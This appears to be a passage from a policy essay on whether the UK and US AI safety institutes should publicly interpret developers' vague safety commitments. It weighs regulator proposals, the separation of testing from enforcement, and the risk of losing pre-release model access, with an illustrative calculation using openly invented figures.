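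In its report of 18 November, the Commons committee called AISI's work invaluable and wanted to protect the voluntary cooperation behind it, but stressed that "AISI is not a regulator". Besides the missing definitions of acceptable risk, the committee found that Britain had no statutory power to obtain models, no independent verification of developers' safety claims and no power to restrict or halt a deployment. It proposed targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, a framework of digital rights, criminal penalties for misusing models and an international convention. Its summary does not assign the new powers to any body.

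Others have been more definite about the institution they want. In September, the MPs and peers on the Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). They favour a new oversight body "with teeth" that would regulate the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). The campaign group ControlAI would instead turn AISI into an independent regulator with the power to enforce safety standards. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a position paper from the Tony Blair Institute, is more cautious. It accepts that a regulator for frontier AI "may eventually be needed", but leaves the timing open because safety standards and the science of the risks are still young. Secretaries of state might hold interim powers.

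Metreweli wants an established requirement that developers give independent researchers access to advanced models before commercial release, and compares this with safety assessment in aviation and medicine. In his speech, Narayan used the history of factory inspection to argue that laws need expert institutions behind them. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, he said, but they achieved little until the state appointed inspectors in 1833, at first only four for thousands of mills. The comparison also suggests that expert institutions need laws, because the inspectors had laws to enforce and AISI has only the companies' promises to interpret.

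In the United States, the Federation of American Scientists is most concerned that the director of the National Security Agency helps set the government's secret threshold and also applies it. It would bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as outside assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The extra stage would take time and money, but the centres already have secure facilities, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department.

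Jay Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law would make the centre harder to neglect or abolish. The bill would meet the first condition only if Congress also gave CAISI the job of interpreting commitments, and would not by itself make the centre independent of the Commerce Department or the White House.

Twenty organisations, including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute, went much further in a letter of 16 September to Senate leaders, published by the advocacy group ARI (2026). They asked Congress to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding safety standards. They also want compulsory independent audits and no federal ban on stronger state laws. They complain that neither lawmakers nor the public can tell whether companies are following even their own commitments. If Congress granted this, the meaning of a voluntary promise would matter less,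 because the law would set the minimum. Someone would still have to interpret the law, since its drafters would probably also need words like "significant".

The best arrangement for now is probably for AISI and CAISI to interpret commitments and for other bodies to enforce them. The institutes know what tests can measure, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already deal with them. A new regulator would take years to acquire the same knowledge. If Parliament or Congress later creates one, that regulator could adopt the institutes' readings, reject them with reasons, or ask the institutes for an opinion before bringing a case. ControlAI's plan would save the cost of a second body, but developers would be speaking to a potential prosecutor whenever they spoke to a tester.

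The Federation's worry about combined roles also applies to this arrangement. An institute that interpreted "significant uplift" and then ran the trial could adjust its reading to fit the result. The danger is smaller than at the National Security Agency, because the reading would be public and nobody would have to obey it. It would be smaller still if the institute published the reading before seeing the results, assigned the reading and the trial to different staff, and let outside laboratories repeat the trial.

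### Whether interpreting would cost the institutes their access

The main objection to this is that the institutes could lose access to unreleased models. Developers share these models because they get expert testing and little trouble in return. If AISI announced that OpenAI had misread its own framework, OpenAI might withhold its next model, and the government would lose early warning of what that model could do. Someone who values that warning above all else would prefer that the institutes not clarify vague promises.

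The institutes have published no readings, so the fact that no developer is known to have withdrawn from testing because of one is weak reassurance. AISI has apparently kept its access despite unwelcome findings about models, but a developer has more to lose from a finding about its promises. Describing the opinion as an interpretation rather than a ruling on compliance helps only a little, because once AISI had defined significant uplift as a 10-point rise, any journalist could compare that definition with the 12 points in a developer's published trial.

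Separating the tester from the regulator solves part of the problem. Developers' staff can speak more freely to a tester who cannot fine them, just as airlines deal with one body that investigates crashes and another that regulates flying. But developers care more about being fined than about which body fines them, so if AISI passes its results to a regulator, they have much the same reason to withhold a model. The separation protects testing best when the interpreter works from published material, as CAISI could have done with GPT-5.3-Codex, because the testing team then doesn't have to share anything it learned in confidence.

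A legal right of access goes further, since a developer that disliked an institute's reading could not lawfully refuse the next test. The institute would still depend partly on the developer's cooperation, because a law can oblige a company to hand over a model but can hardly oblige its engineers to explain odd results, suggest better tests or mention a problem that nobody asked about.

Suppose an institute finds nine of ten serious problems when a developer is helpful, six when the developer does only what the law requires, and two when the institute has to wait for the public release. Suppose also that publishing readings creates a 30% chance that the developer stops being helpful. Without a legal right of access, an institute that publishes can expect to find 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.9 problems. With one, it can expect to find 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.1. On these invented figures, the right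 of access reduces the number of problems missed because of publishing from 2.1 to 0.9. Missing that many may be acceptable in exchange for promises that outsiders can hold developers to.

A legal right of access would help CAISI more than AISI. Congress can legislate for companies based in the United States, which could not easily escape an American law. A British law could reach them mainly through their business in Britain, which Reynolds fears they might delay or give up. In September, a British right of access would have forced American developers to choose between British law and the White House's request, and they would probably have disobeyed the law. An agreement between the two governments might help AISI more than an Act of Parliament, because it would address the pressure that interrupted AISI's access.

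The institutes can also reduce the risk by choosing what to interpret first. Interpreting one company's clause in the week of its biggest release would strain cooperation most. AISI and CAISI could begin with a word that several frameworks share, such as "uplift", invite every developer to comment on a draft, and publish the opinion when none of them has a model close to the threshold.
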